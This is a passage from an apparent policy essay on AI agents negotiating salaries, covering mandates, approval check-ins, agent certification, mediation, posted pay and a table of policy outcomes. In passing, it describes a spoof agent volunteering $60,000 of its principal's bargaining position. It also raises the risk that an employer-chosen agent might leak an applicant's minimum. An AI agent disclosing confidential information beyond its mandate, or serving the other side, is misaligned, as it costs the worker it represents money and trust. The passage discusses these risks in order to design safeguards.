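The duties so far protect the counterpart, but a worker can also lose money because their own agent is careless or misunderstands them. Anthropic has been considering both problems. It consulted law firms, including about pay offers, to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable, according to the October 2026 Financial Times report that Colliander relays. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Neither account includes the firms' advice. In April, Anthropic had said that the legal and policy frameworks for AI that makes deals on people's behalf didn't exist yet.

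Two agents told to seek a fair outcome can still fail to agree. Xie shows that this can happen even when both use the same rule for dividing the surplus, because they have different estimates of it. Suppose the employer would pay up to $90,000, the worker would accept as little as $70,000, and both agents have instructions to split the surplus evenly. Each agent has its own side's limit but must estimate the other's. The employer's agent estimates that the worker would accept $66,000, so it considers $78,000 fair. The worker's agent estimates that the employer would pay $94,000, so it considers $82,000 fair. If both refuse anything worse than their own fair figure, there is no deal, and the employer and worker lose the $20,000 surplus.

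For a worker, the signed mandate that Anthropic explored might set a minimum salary, list facts the agent may not reveal, and state whether the agent can accept an offer and when its authority ends. Loosemore suggests that organizations check an agent's permission before each important action and then issue a receipt, so that the person can see and challenge what the agent did. In pay talks, the mandate should have one part that the employer sees and one that stays private. The employer needs to see that the agent has authority to accept, but also showing the worker's $70,000 minimum would give away the most valuable information the worker has.

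Check-ins catch an agent's mistakes in situations its mandate doesn't cover. An agent could be required to ask for approval before it accepts an offer, reveals anything personal or gives up a benefit worth more than $2,000. This would have stopped the spoof agent Victor from volunteering $60,000. But someone who gets twenty questions in an evening will start approving everything, and an anxious worker may tell the agent to accept an offer it would rightly have refused. Agents should probably check in only before steps that are hard to reverse.

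The Project Swap researchers compared AI agents with licensed professionals. As Colliander reports, they noted that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass exams. AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients.

In a simple version of such a test, the agent could interview the worker, and then each would separately choose one job offer from each of ten pairs, such as $78,000 with two days at home or $82,000 with none. To pass, the agent would have to match the worker on at least nine pairs. In Project Swap, agents matched their principals on 61% of pairs. If each pair is an independent test, an agent with that accuracy would pass about 5% of the time, while one that was right 95% of the time would pass about 91% of the time. The test would take the worker ten minutes, and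 an agent that failed could learn from its mistakes and try again with new pairs.

Certifying bargaining skill would be harder. A broker can compare a share price with public quotes, but nobody outside a company knows the highest salary it would pay. An examiner could instead test the agent against scripted employers with known limits and measure how much of the surplus it wins, whether it ever goes below the worker's minimum, and whether it keeps secrets. Developers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the model. A certificate would guarantee only a minimum standard, so a certified agent could still lose to a much better one. If certification were expensive, it might eliminate the cheap agents that help people who would otherwise bargain alone.

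### Representation, mediation and posted pay

A rule could require an employer that uses an agent to pay for a comparable one for the applicant. Running a second copy of a model costs little compared with a year's salary, and an auditor could check that the agents are comparable by having them swap sides over many simulated negotiations. The main concern is that an agent the employer chose and set up might reveal the lowest offer the applicant would accept, or that the applicant might assume it would and tell the agent nothing. The employer could instead fund an agent that the applicant chooses, much as German employers must pay for some of a works council's outside experts.

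The worker's agent would need information and permission to bargain. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, makes this point about car dealers, who control which prices they disclose and which channels they use to communicate. A buyer with excellent software may still be at a disadvantage if the dealer can deny an independent shopping agent access to those prices and channels. An employer could similarly insist that applicants answer its interviewer themselves, so a worker's right to an agent would have to include a duty on the employer to deal with that agent.

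A union-run agent would have fewer conflicts of interest and could learn from every member who used it. After fifty members had negotiated with the same employer, the agent would know roughly the most that employer will pay, which no applicant could discover alone. The union would pay for the agent, and its members could vote out leaders who ran it badly. But nearly all private-sector workers in the US don't belong to unions, so a professional association or a public agency would have to offer the same service to most of them.

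A neutral mediator would remove most of the haggling. Both sides would tell it their limits in confidence, and it would propose a wage between those limits or report that no deal was possible. This would make an agent's persuasiveness almost irrelevant. Each side could still gain by misstating its limit, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can fully solve that problem. The employer would give up its bargaining advantage, and the worker would have to trust that the mediator's operator wasn't also selling software to employers. An auditor could test for bias by submitting invented limits and checking whether the proposals favored one side.

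Posted pay scales limit how much a capability gap can cost. If an employer posts a range of $78,000 to $82,000 and keeps to it, a worker with even the weakest agent can lose at most $4,000, compared with almost $20,000 when any wage between the two limits is possible. Payroll records would show whether the employer kept to the range. The employer would lose some freedom to pay more for an unusually good candidate, and it could evade the rule by posting a range as wide as $65,000 to $100,000. A scale with fixed steps for experience would make that harder.

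### Three rules applied to one employer

The employer in the earlier example values each job at $90,000 and faces applicants whose reservation wages are spread evenly from $60,000 to $80,000. Its software predicts each reservation wage exactly, and the employer makes each applicant one final offer. The table shows what would happen if a regulator imposed only disclosure, only a data limit or only equal representation. The second column follows one worker whose reservation wage is $70,000, and the last two cover all applicants.

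| Rule | Wage for this worker | Share hired | Average worker surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | 100% | $0 |
| Disclosure | $70,000 | 100% | $0 |
| Data limit that prevents any prediction | $75,000 | 75% | $5,625 |
| Equal agent that can only accept or refuse | $70,000 | 100% | $0 |
| Equal agent that can make counteroffers | $79,474 | 100% | $9,474 |
| The same, with workers five times as impatient as the employer | $73,333 | 100% | $3,333 |

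With disclosure, the worker learns that an agent estimated their minimum and offered exactly that, but they still have to choose between $70,000 and no job. Even learning that the employer would pay $90,000 wouldn't help, because the offer is final. Disclosure would raise the wage only if workers who knew about the prediction began to refuse offers so close to their minimum.

The data limit raises the wage to $75,000 because the employer must again make everyone the same offer. In this model, the quarter of applicants who go unhired lose nothing, since without the limit the employer would have paid them only the minimum they would accept, but the employer loses the profit on those jobs. A less strict limit that let the employer tell which half of the range an applicant was in would save those jobs and leave workers, on average, only $625 worse off than under the strict limit.

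An equally capable agent does not raise the worker's wage if it can only accept or refuse offers, because even the best agent would advise taking $70,000 over no job. If the agent has a right to make counteroffers and both sides are equally patient, the wage rises to $79,474. This assumes that the worker's agent also knows the most the employer would pay, so the employer would have to share its pay data as well as pay for the agent.

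Workers who need money soon, unlike those who can wait, do better with the data limit than with an equal agent. If this worker is five times as impatient as the employer, an equal agent gets them $73,333, which is $1,667 less than the data limit would.
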